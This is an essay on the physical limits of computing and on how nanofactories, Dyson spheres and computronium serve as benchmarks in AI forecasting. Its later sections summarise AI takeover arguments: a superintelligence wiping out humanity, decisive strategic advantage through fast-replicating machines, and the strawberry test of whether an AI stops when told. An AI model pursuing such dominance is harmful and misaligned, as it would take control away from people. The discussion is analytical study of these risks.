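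Lloyd applied these ideas to an imaginary "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. By E = mc², a kilogram contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, about the energy of a 21-megaton bomb. If all of that energy were used for logic, the Margolus-Levitin limit would allow 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. To estimate the memory, Lloyd treated the energy as light trapped in the litre. The light would have a temperature of 590 million K and could store 2 × 10³¹ bits, which is far below the Bekenstein bound.

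Lloyd's laptop could not be built. To use all its energy for computing, it would have to turn all its matter into radiation, which would push outward with a pressure of about 3 × 10¹⁹ newtons per square metre, roughly 300 million times what perfectly aligned chemical bonds could bear. Lloyd also assumes complete control over the state of this radiation, so that every change in it is a chosen step of the computation.

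Errors would be just as hard to deal with, because the laptop has to get rid of them as heat and can only radiate heat through its surface. Lloyd calculates that it would overheat if more than about one operation in ten billion went wrong. Even at that error rate, 4 × 10²⁶ watts would have to flow through the box, slightly more than the Sun's entire output. He concludes that any real machine would have to run more slowly.

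Lloyd points out that some small quantum computers already switch at the Margolus-Levitin limit. They are slow because the energy in their logic is tiny compared with the energy in their mass. The limit is therefore realistic for a given amount of switching energy, but no one knows how to use a kilogram's entire mass-energy for computing.

Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter is more useful. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stored a bit, and the electrical forces between nuclei and electrons did the switching, each bit could change about 10¹⁵ times a second. The total would be 10⁴⁰ operations a second, roughly one fifty-billionth of the ultimate laptop's speed.

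Heat makes even that figure hard to reach. If each of those operations erased a bit at 300 K, the kilogram would give off 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than a million times the power humanity uses. If it could shed only one kilowatt, it could erase a bit only once in about 30 quadrillion operations. Getting data in and out would also be slow. At 10¹² bits a second, reading a memory of 10²³ bits one after another would take about 3,000 years.

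A signal takes about ten billion times as long to cross the ultimate laptop as one of its bits takes to flip, so its parts have to do most of their work without communicating. Compressing the machine shortens the delay but leaves less room for memory. If its kilogram of matter were compressed into a black hole 10⁻²⁷ metres across, it would perform the same number of operations a second but hold only 4 × 10¹⁶ bits. A signal could then go round it in about the time a bit takes to flip. Lloyd estimates that the black hole would evaporate after some 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. Whether anyone could program it or read the answer depends on a theory of quantum gravity that physicists don't yet have.

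### What a star could pay for

Suppose that a Dyson swarm spends the Sun's 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts on erasing bits at 300 K. Dividing by the cost of one erasure gives

3.8 × 10²⁶ / 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ erasures a second

Lloyd's figure for one kilogram is 4,000 times the figure for the whole star, but the two aren't directly comparable. Lloyd counted operations, which may erase nothing, whereas the figure for the star is a count of erasures.

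At 30 K, each erasure takes a tenth as much energy as at 300 K, so the same power allows 1.3 × 10⁴⁸ erasures a second. But the sphere's radius scales as 1/T², so it increases a hundredfold, from 1.7 AU to 170 AU, more than five times Neptune's distance from the Sun. Even at 0.77 grams per square metre, as in the lightest floating absorbers, the sphere would have about the mass of the Earth. A signal would take nearly two days to cross it, compared with 28 minutes at 300 K.

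Jason Wright's paper *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* gives a more exact formula for the rate:

r = (4/3) × L/(kT ln 2) × (1 − T/T⋆)

L is the star's output, T is the sphere's temperature and T⋆ is the star's surface temperature. The last factor is the usual limit on how much work an engine can get from a hot source and a cooler sink. The 4/3 appears because thermal radiation carries away a third more entropy, or disorder, per joule than heat flowing into a body at the same temperature. For the Sun and a sphere at 300 K, the corrections raise the answer only from 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ to 1.7 × 10⁴⁷.

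The same formula implies that the nested shells of a Matrioshka brain compute no faster than the outermost shell would alone. Suppose an inner shell at temperature T₁ surrounds the star and an outer shell at T₂ surrounds both. Apart from constants, the inner shell computes at a rate of 1/T₁ − 1/T⋆ and the outer one at 1/T₂ − 1/T₁. These rates add up to 1/T₂ − 1/T⋆, which is what the outer shell could have achieved without the inner one. If the engines that turn light into power are imperfect, as in Wright's model, extra shells reduce the total.

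Nested shells could still help a civilisation whose computers are far from the Landauer limit. If an operation takes the same energy at any temperature, colder computers have no advantage, and the aim is to use each joule several times before radiating it away. Wright calculates that five shells, at 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 K, could together do work equal to 3.56 times the star's energy output, whereas a single shell can't exceed that output. A Matrioshka brain would therefore suit inefficient computers better than those operating at the Landauer limit. The 10 K shell would have a radius of about 1,500 AU.

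### Computing without erasing

All these rates assume that the computer erases bits. In 1973 Charles Bennett, a colleague of Landauer's at IBM, showed that a computer could avoid nearly all erasure by using only operations that can run backwards. One such operation, the Toffoli gate, has three inputs. It leaves the first two unchanged and flips the third only if both of those are 1. If the third input starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the first two. Because the original inputs are still there, the gate erases no information.

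A long calculation done this way fills the memory with intermediate results, and erasing them would release the heat that reversible computing avoids. Bennett's solution is to copy out the answer and then run the calculation in reverse, which returns the memory to its starting state. The computer then has to give off heat only for setting up the input and keeping the answer. Bennett's method takes roughly twice as many steps and needs room for all the intermediate results. Later methods can use less memory but take more steps.

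Slowness is another cost. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, describe it as a kind of friction, which produces entropy in inverse proportion to the time each operation takes. Running at half the speed halves this cost, but errors from heat and other disturbances keep arriving while the computer works, and correcting them requires erasure. If t is the time per operation, the total cost of each operation is

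a/t + bt

where a measures the friction and b the rate of errors. The cost is lowest, at 2√(ab), when t = √(a/b). A slower computer would lose more to errors than it saved on friction. Making the hardware four times less error-prone would halve the minimum cost, but the computer would have to run at half the speed to benefit.

Running more reversible chips in parallel can make up for the lost speed and still use less energy than fewer fast chips (Quanta Magazine, 2025). When friction causes most of the energy loss, ten chips at a tenth of the speed match the output of one chip at full speed and produce a tenth of the heat. The method suits AI, which already splits its calculations among many processors. Because it needs more chips, it is much less attractive when matter is scarce than when energy is.

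Reversible computing doesn't remove the Landauer limit from a Dyson sphere. Wright notes that even a reversible computer has to dispose of its errors, so the rate at which the sphere can shed entropy still limits how much it can compute. But each erasure might support a million useful operations, or a trillion, depending on how rarely the hardware fails. No one can give a firm figure because such machines don't exist.

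### Reversible chips and a cold memory bit

Existing reversible hardware is at an early stage. Vaire Computing, founded in London in 2021, has built a test chip named Ice River. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that in an August 2025 test the chip used about 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Ice River combines reversible logic with a power supply that raises and lowers the voltage gradually, so some of the energy flows back for the next operation. An ordinary chip switches its voltage abruptly and turns that energy into heat. Vaire's Michael Frank says Ice River is the first chip to include both reversible logic and this kind of power supply.

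That May, Vaire had announced a higher saving of 50 per cent in its initial tests, according to *Startup working on ‘reversible computing’ chip for AI* (Kahn, 2025), though the two percentages may not measure the same thing. Reversible circuits also need more complex gates and some extra power to operate them, according to eeNews Europe. In Science News, Erik DeBenedictis of the computing company Zettaflops judged Vaire "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before, while Aatmesh Shrivastava of Northeastern University expected the technology to take a long time to become mainstream.

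That assessment still holds a year later. Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* described the company's silicon as proof of concept in April 2026, and t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* said that September that further demonstrators had to follow. Vaire says it has a "deep belief" that all computation will be reversible in 15 years. A 30 per cent saving is enough to interest a data centre owner, but it is little evidence for any date, and the benefit physics permits is many thousands of times larger.

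Physicists have come much closer to the Landauer limit with a single bit. Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, used a vortex, a tiny whirlpool of current in a superconductor, which can settle in either of two neighbouring positions that can represent 0 and 1. A magnetic sensor near the vortex registered random jumps between two levels, and the signal disappeared when the sensor was a micrometre away. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, puts the energy of a flip at about five times the limit and mentions a claimed millionfold advantage over today's chips.

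The bit works at −269 °C, however, and the refrigerator uses power too. To move an amount of heat Q from a computer at temperature T to surroundings at a higher temperature Tₛ takes at least Q(Tₛ − T)/T of work. For one erasure, Q is kT ln 2. Adding the work to the original heat gives

kT ln 2 + k(Tₛ − T) ln 2 = kTₛ ln 2

This is exactly the energy the erasure would have needed at the temperature of the surroundings, so refrigeration can't avoid the Landauer limit. For the vortex bit in a warm room, even a perfect refrigerator would multiply the energy by about 72 and cut the millionfold advantage to about 14,000, and a real one would use more.

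A factor of 14,000 would still be enormous. If the claimed advantage is right, today's chips use about 70,000 times the room-temperature Landauer limit per flip, so they may have a lot of room for improvement. But the experiment involved only one memory bit. A computer also needs logic, wiring and a way to read billions of bits without using more energy than the flips saved.

### Hot and compact, or cold and large

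Since refrigeration cancels the benefit of the cold, a designer who wants erasures to use little energy has to put the computer somewhere already cold. Garrett (2026), in *Slysh haloes*, argues that mature civilisations would do this. He proposes looking for thin swarms of computers in the outer parts of planetary systems, about 100 to 3,000 AU from a star like the Sun, where they would be at 28 to 5 K. The name honours V. I. Slysh, who argued in 1985 that efficiency would favour low temperatures for such structures.

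The main attraction of computing at 10 K rather than 300 K is that each joule can erase thirty times as many bits. Garrett adds that superconducting hardware far from the Sun would need no refrigerators. Materials that superconduct below about 93 K would stay cold enough beyond 9 AU, and niobium, which needs 9.3 K, beyond about 900 AU. The swarm would still have to radiate all the power it used, though at longer wavelengths and from a larger surface, so being cold would not by itself make it hard to see.

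Wright reached the opposite conclusion by treating matter as scarce. For a complete sphere, the rate of computation grows only as the fourth root of the mass, so doubling the rate takes sixteen times the mass. If there is only enough material for a small swarm, it should be as near the star as possible. In Wright's idealised model, a single computing satellite would do best less than two solar radii from the Sun's centre, at over 4,000 K. Any real satellite would melt there, so how close it could go would depend on how much heat its components could withstand.

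Garrett accepts these scalings but replies that the supply of matter need not be the limit. Thin film weighs little, and the comets and other debris far from a star are the easiest material in its system to obtain. A long-lived civilisation should also care more about how much it can compute in total with its energy than about the effort of construction.

The disagreement comes down to two rates, erasures per joule and erasures per second per square metre. For a panel at temperature T that radiates from both faces, the first is proportional to 1/T and the second to T³, because the power it can radiate grows as T⁴. A square metre at 300 K can radiate 920 watts, enough for 3 × 10²³ erasures a second. At 12 K, it can radiate only 2.3 milliwatts, enough for 2 × 10¹⁹. Cooling the panel from 300 K to 12 K therefore allows 25 times as many erasures per joule but reduces the number per second by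 a factor of 16,000.

That makes it odd for the owners of Garrett's swarms to economise on energy. The swarms he hopes to detect in existing surveys would use between a ten-millionth and a ten-thousandth of their star's light, and their owners could compute far more by moving the same panels inward. Energy becomes scarce only when a swarm already catches most of the light, and by Wright's fourth-root law each further gain then takes much more material. The cold design makes most sense for someone with a great deal of spare matter, or with superconducting or quantum machines that fail when warm.

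Garrett also points out that astronomers have searched the warm end of the range well but have hardly searched the cold end. This is a good reason to look for cold swarms even if they are less likely.

Delay favours the compact design. In *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop*, a report on a meeting about very large artificial minds, mostly around black holes, Curtis, Adams and colleagues (2026) put the delay in a mind spread around a Sun-like star at about ten minutes. They suggest that delay may matter more than power in deciding whether such a system is one mind or a federation of many. A processor that takes a billion steps a second would take 600 billion steps before it heard from the far side. At 550 AU the wait would be about six days. Such delays would hardly matter for calculations that split into independent pieces, but they could cripple a mind whose parts had to agree on each decision.

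### Waiting for a colder universe

The argument for computing in the cold is also an argument for waiting, because the universe is cooling. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) suggest in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that advanced civilisations may be dormant until it gets colder, which could explain why we see no aliens. They call this aestivation, after the dormancy of some animals in hot summers.

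Space is filled with faint radiation left over from the early universe, now at about 2.7 K. This background cools as space expands, and after about 1.4 trillion years it should fall below a floor of roughly 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K, set by radiation that the expansion itself produces. The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so a joule saved until then would allow about 10³⁰ times as many erasures. Reversible computing would not remove the incentive to wait, because a civilisation would still need to erase bits to prepare fresh memory and correct errors. Without the floor, a patient civilisation would never start computing, because waiting longer would always allow more erasures.

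The plan requires a civilisation that cares about the far future almost as much as about the present, keeps its agreements for a trillion years and can guard its supplies against others. Sandberg and colleagues defend each of these assumptions at length, but Bennett and colleagues dispute the physics behind the plan.

They argue that a computer can put its waste entropy into anything that is not yet in equilibrium, not just the cosmic background, and that the present universe is full of such things. For example, one block of material might be at 400 K and another at 100 K, with each taking 1,000 joules to warm by one degree. An engine running between them can power the erasure of bits and put the resulting heat into the colder block. By the time both blocks reach 250 K, it can have erased about 5 × 10²⁵ bits. This number doesn't depend on the temperature of outer space, so a civilisation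 gains nothing by postponing the erasure.

Waiting does help once everything within reach has settled to a single temperature, because the only remaining source of work is then the temperature difference between that matter and the cooling background. Using this difference continually, a little at a time, would yield almost nothing, while waiting for the coldest background would yield the full benefit. Even then, Bennett and colleagues say, a civilisation could trap some background radiation in a large container and use it as another block. It has an incentive to wait only once it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used it up.

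Bennett and colleagues make the stronger argument. Sandberg confirmed that they had summarised his reasoning fairly, and the flaw they identify does not depend on any detail of future technology. However, their reply assumes near-perfect engineering, because it requires a civilisation to keep its waste entropy in matter that it controls. A Dyson sphere that radiates into space doesn't do this, so a civilisation with a store of fuel could still get less computation by burning it now in such a machine than by waiting. This concern hardly applies to starlight, since any light a swarm doesn't catch is lost and its owners might as well compute with it now.

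### Operations and intelligence

None of these limits determines how much intelligence a given amount of computing can produce. A machine that fills its memory with random bits and erases them again can run as close to the Landauer limit as one that proves theorems. The value of the computing depends on the program, and for some programs more power achieves little. Suppose a swarm at 300 K tried to guess a secret key by testing every possibility, erasing one bit per attempt. In a year it could test every 181-bit key. Cooling the swarm to 30 K would add about three bits. Testing every 256-bit key, a length in everyday use, would take the swarm at 300 K about 3 × 10²² years, whereas someone who found a serious weakness in the cipher might need only an ordinary computer.

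Extra computing may improve intelligence much more than it improves this kind of search, or the gains may level off. Estimates of how many minds a star could support also require an assumption, not given by physics, about how much computing a mind takes.

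## Why these technologies are used to measure AI

Writers on AI bring up APM, Dyson spheres and computronium for four purposes: to mark a level of capability, to set a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, to illustrate how one party could overpower all the others, and to estimate how much the future is worth. These purposes need different evidence. A forecast of when AI will be able to build a Dyson sphere is of little use unless people can agree on whether it has come true, but an estimate of the future's value can be wrong by a factor of a trillion and still support the same conclusion.

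### A threshold for capability

In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* (2023), Dwarkesh Patel asked Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had led OpenAI's language model alignment team, when there would be an AI capable of building a Dyson sphere. Christiano gave a 15 per cent chance by 2030 and a 40 per cent chance by 2040.

He wasn't firmly committed to these numbers. He called the question slightly odd, because a Dyson sphere takes a great deal of physical infrastructure and the ability to build one is "a property of a civilization". The estimates were six to nine months old, and he later said the 40 per cent figure might date from before the release of ChatGPT. When he tried to work out the 2040 figure again during the conversation, he got about 60 per cent, and he had no idea which of the two he would endorse on reflection.

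Most of his reasoning about 2030 concerned jobs. He thought AI would have to be doing human jobs within three or four years to leave time for everything else. He gave a 50 per cent chance that a model with roughly 100,000 times the effective training computation of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, would be smart enough. He gave another 50 per cent chance that such a model could replace workers without much more engineering. Together these give a 25 per cent chance, which he lowered to account for deliberate slowdowns, clumsy deployment and the possibility that nobody would train so large a model in time.

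The Dyson sphere is a label for AI well beyond the level needed to replace human workers, and none of these steps involves launching a collector or mining a planet. Christiano expected the gap between the two levels of AI to be short. He told Patel it might be a couple of years, or only weeks or months if measured from AI that could do literally all human cognitive work.

Such a short gap is hard to believe if "capable of building" means "having built". To match the Sun's output, humanity's energy use would have to grow by a factor of 20 trillion, which takes 44 doublings. Doing that in two years would require a doubling every 17 days, whereas Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors double every eight and a half months. But Christiano also gave the scale of the industrial growth as a reason to doubt the 2030 date, and that scale would matter much less if the AI only had to know how to build a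 Dyson sphere.

He also used two sizes of Dyson sphere. He first took the term to mean about a billion times the sunlight that falls on the Earth, which is a little under half of the Sun's output. Soon afterwards he spoke of billionfold growth from today. If he meant energy use, that is only about a twenty-thousandth of the Sun's output. The two sizes differ by a factor of about ten thousand, which doesn't matter in conversation, but anyone who wants to bet on the forecast has to choose one.

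### A lower bound on what superintelligence could do

Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that a superintelligence would probably wipe out humanity. In the online supplement *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, they reason that a superintelligence should be able to build machines at least as good as those in Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992), because Drexler chose designs that were easy to analyse, even where better ones seemed likely. For example, his computers were made of sliding diamond rods because these were easier to calculate at the time than electronics at that scale. In 1996 he and Merkle analysed a less cautious design and calculated that it would give off one ten-thousandth as much heat per operation.

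Drexler's cautious assumptions about heat and speed give a lower bound on how well the machines would perform, provided they work at all. Those assumptions don't help answer Smalley's question of how many reactions work reliably under mechanical control.

One of the supplement's examples shows that an apparent improvement can have a hidden drawback. Drexler's positioning arm needed millions of atoms, while a later attempt to draw such an arm atom by atom needed only 2,596. But a smaller arm bends more easily. If the new arm had the same shape and material as a four-million-atom arm, it would be about a twelfth as stiff, and heat would make its tip wander more than three times as far. A stubbier shape might avoid this but would reduce the arm's reach.

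Yudkowsky and Soares write that their guess about nanotechnology "isn't critical to the argument" of their book. In its story of an AI takeover, they deliberately give the AI no general ability to do atomically precise manufacturing, because they think a superintelligence could win without it. Whether nanofactories are possible therefore has little bearing on whether the book is right, since its main claims are about what AI systems will want and whether people can control them.

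In the book's more ambitious ending, the AI uses the hydrogen in stars as fuel, boils the oceans to cool its machinery and grows into minds the size of stars. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that each of these technologies is speculative, but think it is easier to predict that a superintelligence would come close to the physical limits. They add that exactly how close doesn't matter, because the ending is meant to give a sense of scale.

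Judging whether a superintelligence has "come close to the limits" is harder than it sounds, because the answer depends on which limit is meant. For a kilogram of matter, Lloyd's physical limit on computing speed is about 50 billion times higher than his estimate for ordinary atoms. A superintelligence might reach the lower figure and find no way to go further.

### An advantage over everyone else

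In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead large enough to take over the world a decisive strategic advantage. Whether a technology provides one depends on what everyone else has. The online encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that could have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 but might not be today. A nanofactory would therefore be decisive only if its owner's rivals had neither a nanofactory nor a defence against one.

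The shorter the doubling time, the shorter the head start needed for a decisive advantage. If two rivals have nanofactories that can double in number every hour, and one starts a day earlier, the leader's 24 extra doublings give it 17 million times as much machinery as its rival, provided nothing else limits growth. With Armstrong and Sandberg's solar collectors, a year's lead gives only 2.7 times as much. APM is therefore a much better example of a decisive advantage than a Dyson sphere, which would also take decades to build, in view of telescopes. In practice, nanofactories would soon run short of feedstock, power or cooling, so the leader would have to turn its early lead into a lasting advantage before that happened.

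Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* that a lead of only months might be enough for an AI to destroy all its competitors, human or artificial. They cite Freitas's calculation that microscopic machines running on sunlight and air could multiply enough to darken the whole sky in less than three days. Such machines would have to gather their own materials from dirty air and survive weather and radiation, which would require further invention beyond the sealed factories described in *Nanosystems*. The owner of a sealed factory could still mass-produce weapons, but would need a way to deliver them and protection against retaliation.

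An AI also does not need a decisive advantage to cause a catastrophe. One that destroyed civilisation and itself in the same attack would have caused a catastrophe without ever dominating the world.

Yudkowsky's best-known example of a dangerous capability is a harmless request, which Soares describes in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). The request is for an AI to put two strawberries on a plate that are identical down to the cellular but not the molecular level, and then do nothing else. Making the copy requires great technical ability. Getting strawberries rather than something else shows that people can direct the AI, and the last condition tests whether it will stop. An AI that could copy a strawberry this precisely could presumably make many other things as precisely, including things that would give its owner power over everyone else.

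The strawberries are easier to judge than a Dyson sphere, because a laboratory could slice up both fruits and compare them under a microscope without waiting decades. But passing would not prove that the AI had invented APM. The fruits' molecules are allowed to differ, so an enormous programme of ordinary plant biology might be enough, growing both fruits from genetically identical tissue and correcting the growth of individual cells with light. Failing could be just as hard to interpret, because an AI that cared about people might make the strawberries but then fail by refusing to stand idle while patients died of diseases it knew how to cure.

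### How much is at stake

Bostrom uses "technological maturity" to mean the point at which a civilisation's productivity and control over nature are close to the maximum feasible. Nanofactories, Dyson swarms and computronium are guesses about what such a civilisation would have. These guesses are used to estimate how much good or harm could eventually happen, so it hardly matters when the technologies arrive.

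The calculation that made this famous is in Bostrom (2003), *Astronomical Waste*. He takes 10⁴² operations a second as the computing power that advanced nanotechnology could draw from one star, and 10¹⁷ operations a second as enough to match a human brain. One star could then run

10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10²⁵

human minds at once. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars, which makes 10³⁸ minds. If a life lasts a century, every century that humanity delays settling the supercluster costs 10³⁸ possible lives, or roughly 10²⁹ for each second.

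The figure for the star, 10⁴² operations a second, is the safer of the two inputs. Dividing the Sun's output by that rate gives about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation, which is 130,000 times the Landauer limit at room temperature. Present chips use roughly 70,000 times the limit to flip a single bit, and one arithmetical operation takes many flips, so Bostrom's machines would have to be much more efficient than ours but could still use far more energy than the limit.

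The figure for the brain is much less certain. It includes almost nothing for simulating the surroundings. If matching a brain took 10²⁵ operations a second, a star could run 10¹⁷ minds instead of 10²⁵. The figure also assumes that a mind on a computer would have experiences that matter. If simulated minds felt nothing, there would be no lives worth counting.

Bostrom therefore offers a second estimate for people with bodies, which doesn't require computronium. He assumes that an average star could sustain 10 billion people, about as many as the Earth may hold this century. That gives 10²³ people in the supercluster and a loss of more than 10 trillion possible lives for every second of delay. He also mentions an estimate of 10⁴⁶ lives a century, much higher than either of his own, but sets it aside because it assumes that civilisation could use all the energy the galaxies lose.

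His later figure, in *Superintelligence*, covers everything that humanity could ever reach. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of one chapter, gives it as at least 10⁸⁵ operations, or 10⁵⁸ human lives. That is 10²⁷ operations per life, or about 3 × 10¹⁷ a second over a century, so the assumption about the brain has barely changed.

The two estimates in the 2003 paper differ by a factor of 10¹⁵, but Bostrom concludes from both that safety should come before speed in colonising space. Each second of delay loses many lives, but extinction would lose all the billions of years that galaxies last. If the usable future lasts a billion years, raising the chance of having it by one percentage point is worth as much as avoiding 10 million years of delay. The number of lives per star appears on both sides of this comparison and cancels out, so the argument would hold even if computronium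 were impossible.

Bostrom's comparison depends much more on ethical assumptions than on engineering ones. It assumes that it is a loss when a possible future person never exists. For someone concerned only with people who are alive now or will exist anyway, sudden extinction in 2003 would have taken about 40 years of life from each of six billion people. Bostrom treats that as a very large disaster, like poverty and disease, but not one that automatically outweighs every other. Someone with this view might even favour faster technological development, because living people can benefit from advanced technology only if it arrives before they die.

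### The problem with "capable"

Christiano's threshold became the subject of *When we will have an AI capable of building a Dyson Sphere?*, a market on Manifold, a website where people mostly bet play money on future events. The market's rules add little to its title, and its creator promised to judge by the spirit of the question. One trader asked whether the AI only had to devise the plans or also had to command enough industry to produce the sphere by the stated date. The creator answered that it had to be capable of wielding enough productive capacity to build one. One commenter half-jokingly suggested asking the AI whether it could, but nobody had a good way to test this.

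"Capable" might mean three things here. If the AI only has to design a sphere, experts could examine its plans, but they could not confirm the most doubtful parts without trying them, such as turning rock into working collectors within five years or steering billions of collectors without a collision. If the AI has to be able to direct the work, testing it would require putting it in charge of a large part of the world's industry. If it has to have built the sphere, the test is clear, but no one would know the result until the project was over.

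Another trader on Manifold remarked that humans are arguably already capable of building a Dyson sphere, since it "just takes a long time". *Superintelligence 8* reports that Bostrom similarly considers human intelligence sufficient for taking over much of the accessible universe, if the civilisation is patient, careful, united and unopposed. Without a deadline, the benchmark may therefore not distinguish an advanced AI from humans. Someone replied to the trader that time would probably be a factor, but nobody said how much.

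Other markets avoid the problem because they are about a finished sphere. Manifold's *Will there be a Dyson Sphere around the Sun before 2110?* requires a structure that extends all the way round the Sun and can harness at least 1 per cent of its output. The table compares the odds in April 2025 with Christiano's.

| By | Christiano: AI able to build one | Manifold: AI able to build one | Manifold: sphere in place |
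|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 15% | 8% | 2% |
| 2040 | 40% | 40% | 4% |
| 2050 | no estimate | 49% | 9% |

For 2040, the odds of a Dyson sphere existing are a tenth of the odds of an AI that could build one. It makes sense that they are lower, but the exact figures are unreliable. In the market on capability, "by 2050" stood at 49 per cent and "never, or later than 2050" at 54, which adds up to 103. A 2 per cent chance of a finished sphere before 2030 was also far too high in April 2025, when nobody had put a single collector near Mercury. Traders have little reason to correct such an estimate, since they would tie up their play money for years to win a tiny amount.

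Manifold's *Before what year will human civilization build a Dyson Sphere?* has the clearest rules. The sphere must capture and use 1 per cent of the Sun's output, and three independent space agencies must confirm it. The builders may be humans, an AI that shares their goals or a rogue AI, although three independent space agencies might not exist to confirm a sphere built by a rogue AI.

One per cent of the Sun's output is about 200 billion times what humanity uses today. At the steady growth rate in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, a swarm that started from one square kilometre of panels would take about 34 years to capture that much and only five more to surround the Sun completely. Anyone who waited for the capability market to settle before preparing for advanced AI would start far too late. A trader on the market proposed asking instead when an AI would begin "serious construction". Construction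 would begin decades earlier, but a major government could arguably start a small mining operation on Mercury today, so the answer would depend on what counted as "serious".

A system could also pass the test without being very intelligent. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan needs self-copying machines that can mine, smelt and launch, but they don't need to write novels or prove theorems. Human engineers could conceivably design them over a century and leave them to run. A specialised chemistry program might likewise find the reactions for a nanofactory and be useless at everything else. Conversely, a superintelligence could fail the test. It could not build a Dyson sphere without access to rockets, and no AI could build a nanofactory if the necessary reactions don't exist.

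APM would be easier to judge than computronium. Snodin's definition of advanced nanotechnology would make a good test for APM because it sets a price per kilogram and a maximum time for a system to produce its own weight. It also excludes CBN's 18 atoms. Computronium has no natural threshold, since every computer falls somewhere on a scale from very poor to perfect. The superconducting memory bit that Fridman and colleagues made would already pass a test that required only an energy within ten times the Landauer limit, even though it cannot compute anything.

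### Nearer yardsticks

Economic growth is the most obvious alternative measure. The world economy grows by about 3 per cent a year, and if AI raised that to 30 per cent for several years, nobody would need to argue about definitions. Governments already collect the figures, but they publish them late, and growth would lag behind the technology because companies take years to reorganise and laws can delay changes. An AI that could design a new weapon might not affect the statistics at all. Growth of 30 per cent is also a far lower bar than a Dyson sphere, since an economy growing at that rate would need 79 years to become a billion times larger.

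The research organisation METR measures the length of the tasks that AI can handle. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a given model succeeds half the time. Increases in that length give warning of more capable AI, whereas checking for a Dyson sphere would show no change for years. But METR introduced the measure only in March 2025, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) already described measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with METR's current tasks. Longer tasks are expensive to create and to time. The method also can't be applied to building a nanofactory, because it requires timing skilled people and no human has built one.

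The distant technologies appeal as measures partly because no model will achieve them within fourteen months. But they are too distant to be useful for comparing this year's model with last year's, the comparison people deciding on safety rules usually need.

Expert-level performance at every cognitive task is closer to what most forecasters want to know. It doesn't depend on launching rockets or mining ore, and examiners can test it one field at a time. But a single skill that AI still lacked could delay this milestone for years after AI had changed everything else. Christiano also expects a gap. In his conversation with Patel, he predicted that AI labour would command high wages compared with human labour well before AI could do everything a person can.

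A better use for these technologies may be to ask how hard they would be to develop with a given level of AI. In Epoch AI's essay, JS Denain and Anson Ho suggest picking one technology and defining it concretely, for example as a probe that lands in a new star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onward at a large fraction of the speed of light. The forecaster then assumes a particular level of AI, such as a program that can take over any remote worker's job, and works out the difficulty from there.

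The date Patel asked for depends on both how fast AI progresses and how difficult the technology is. Christiano's figure for 2040 rose from 40 to 60 per cent during the interview, but a listener could not tell from the numbers alone whether he had become more hopeful about language models or about mining Mercury.

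## How fast capable AI could turn ideas into machines

Ajeya Cotra forecasts molecular nanotechnology within "a year or two" of a vast population of superhuman AI agents being at work. She gives more of her reasoning in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast on AI. She expects AI to outperform the best human experts at every task a person can do from a computer, probably in the early 2030s. It could then use human labour to build robots for itself. Within perhaps another year or two, the robots could run the chip factories, repair them and gather the raw materials. Cotra says she is very unsure how hard this would be.

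Cotra allows about as much time for a nanofactory as for an industry that made more chips and robots, even though the industry would be copying existing machines and nobody has made most of a nanofactory's parts. Yudkowsky and Soares give a reason for such optimism in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*. They guess that a superintelligence could work out nanotechnology because doing so seems "mostly like a cognitive challenge". They expect it to think at least 10,000 times faster than people, and they don't expect testing to take very long. They limit the guess to superintelligence, and allow that the first AI systems smarter than humans might fall well short of what physics permits.

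### Estimating the difficulty

Epoch AI's Denain and Ho identify two claims in forecasts like Cotra's. The first, which they consider quite plausible, is that automating AI research would quickly make AI far better than human experts. The second is that enough of this AI could build science-fiction technologies within a few years. Hardly anyone has studied the second claim, although whether it holds depends heavily on the technology. For example, a nuclear weapon is harder to develop than an axe, for AI as well as for humans.

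Denain and Ho's remedy is to estimate how hard one well-defined technology would be for a given level of AI. This requires explicit assumptions, which might include, for example, that each AI worker runs on a single Nvidia H100 chip. The forecaster would also need to assume how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machinery they control. The forecaster could then change these assumptions one at a time to see which matter.

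Economists have estimated how AI could affect growth, but Epoch AI argues that GDP is a poor guide to when any particular technology will arrive. The fact that fruit flies can double in number within days doesn't mean that factories can. Exploratory engineering is closest to what Denain and Ho want, though they would add explicit assumptions about AI. They know of only one public example, a study of solar power by the physicist Damon Binder. They cite the successes of Tsiolkovsky and Clarke in response to people who think the future is too uncertain for this kind of work.

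A harder objection is that nobody can model a superintelligence, just as a beginner at chess can't predict a grandmaster's moves. Epoch AI suggests modelling something weaker, such as a billion AIs that each match the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. If those AIs could build a nanofactory in a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. If the weaker AIs would fail, a superintelligence might still succeed, but the forecaster would at least know which obstacle it had to overcome.

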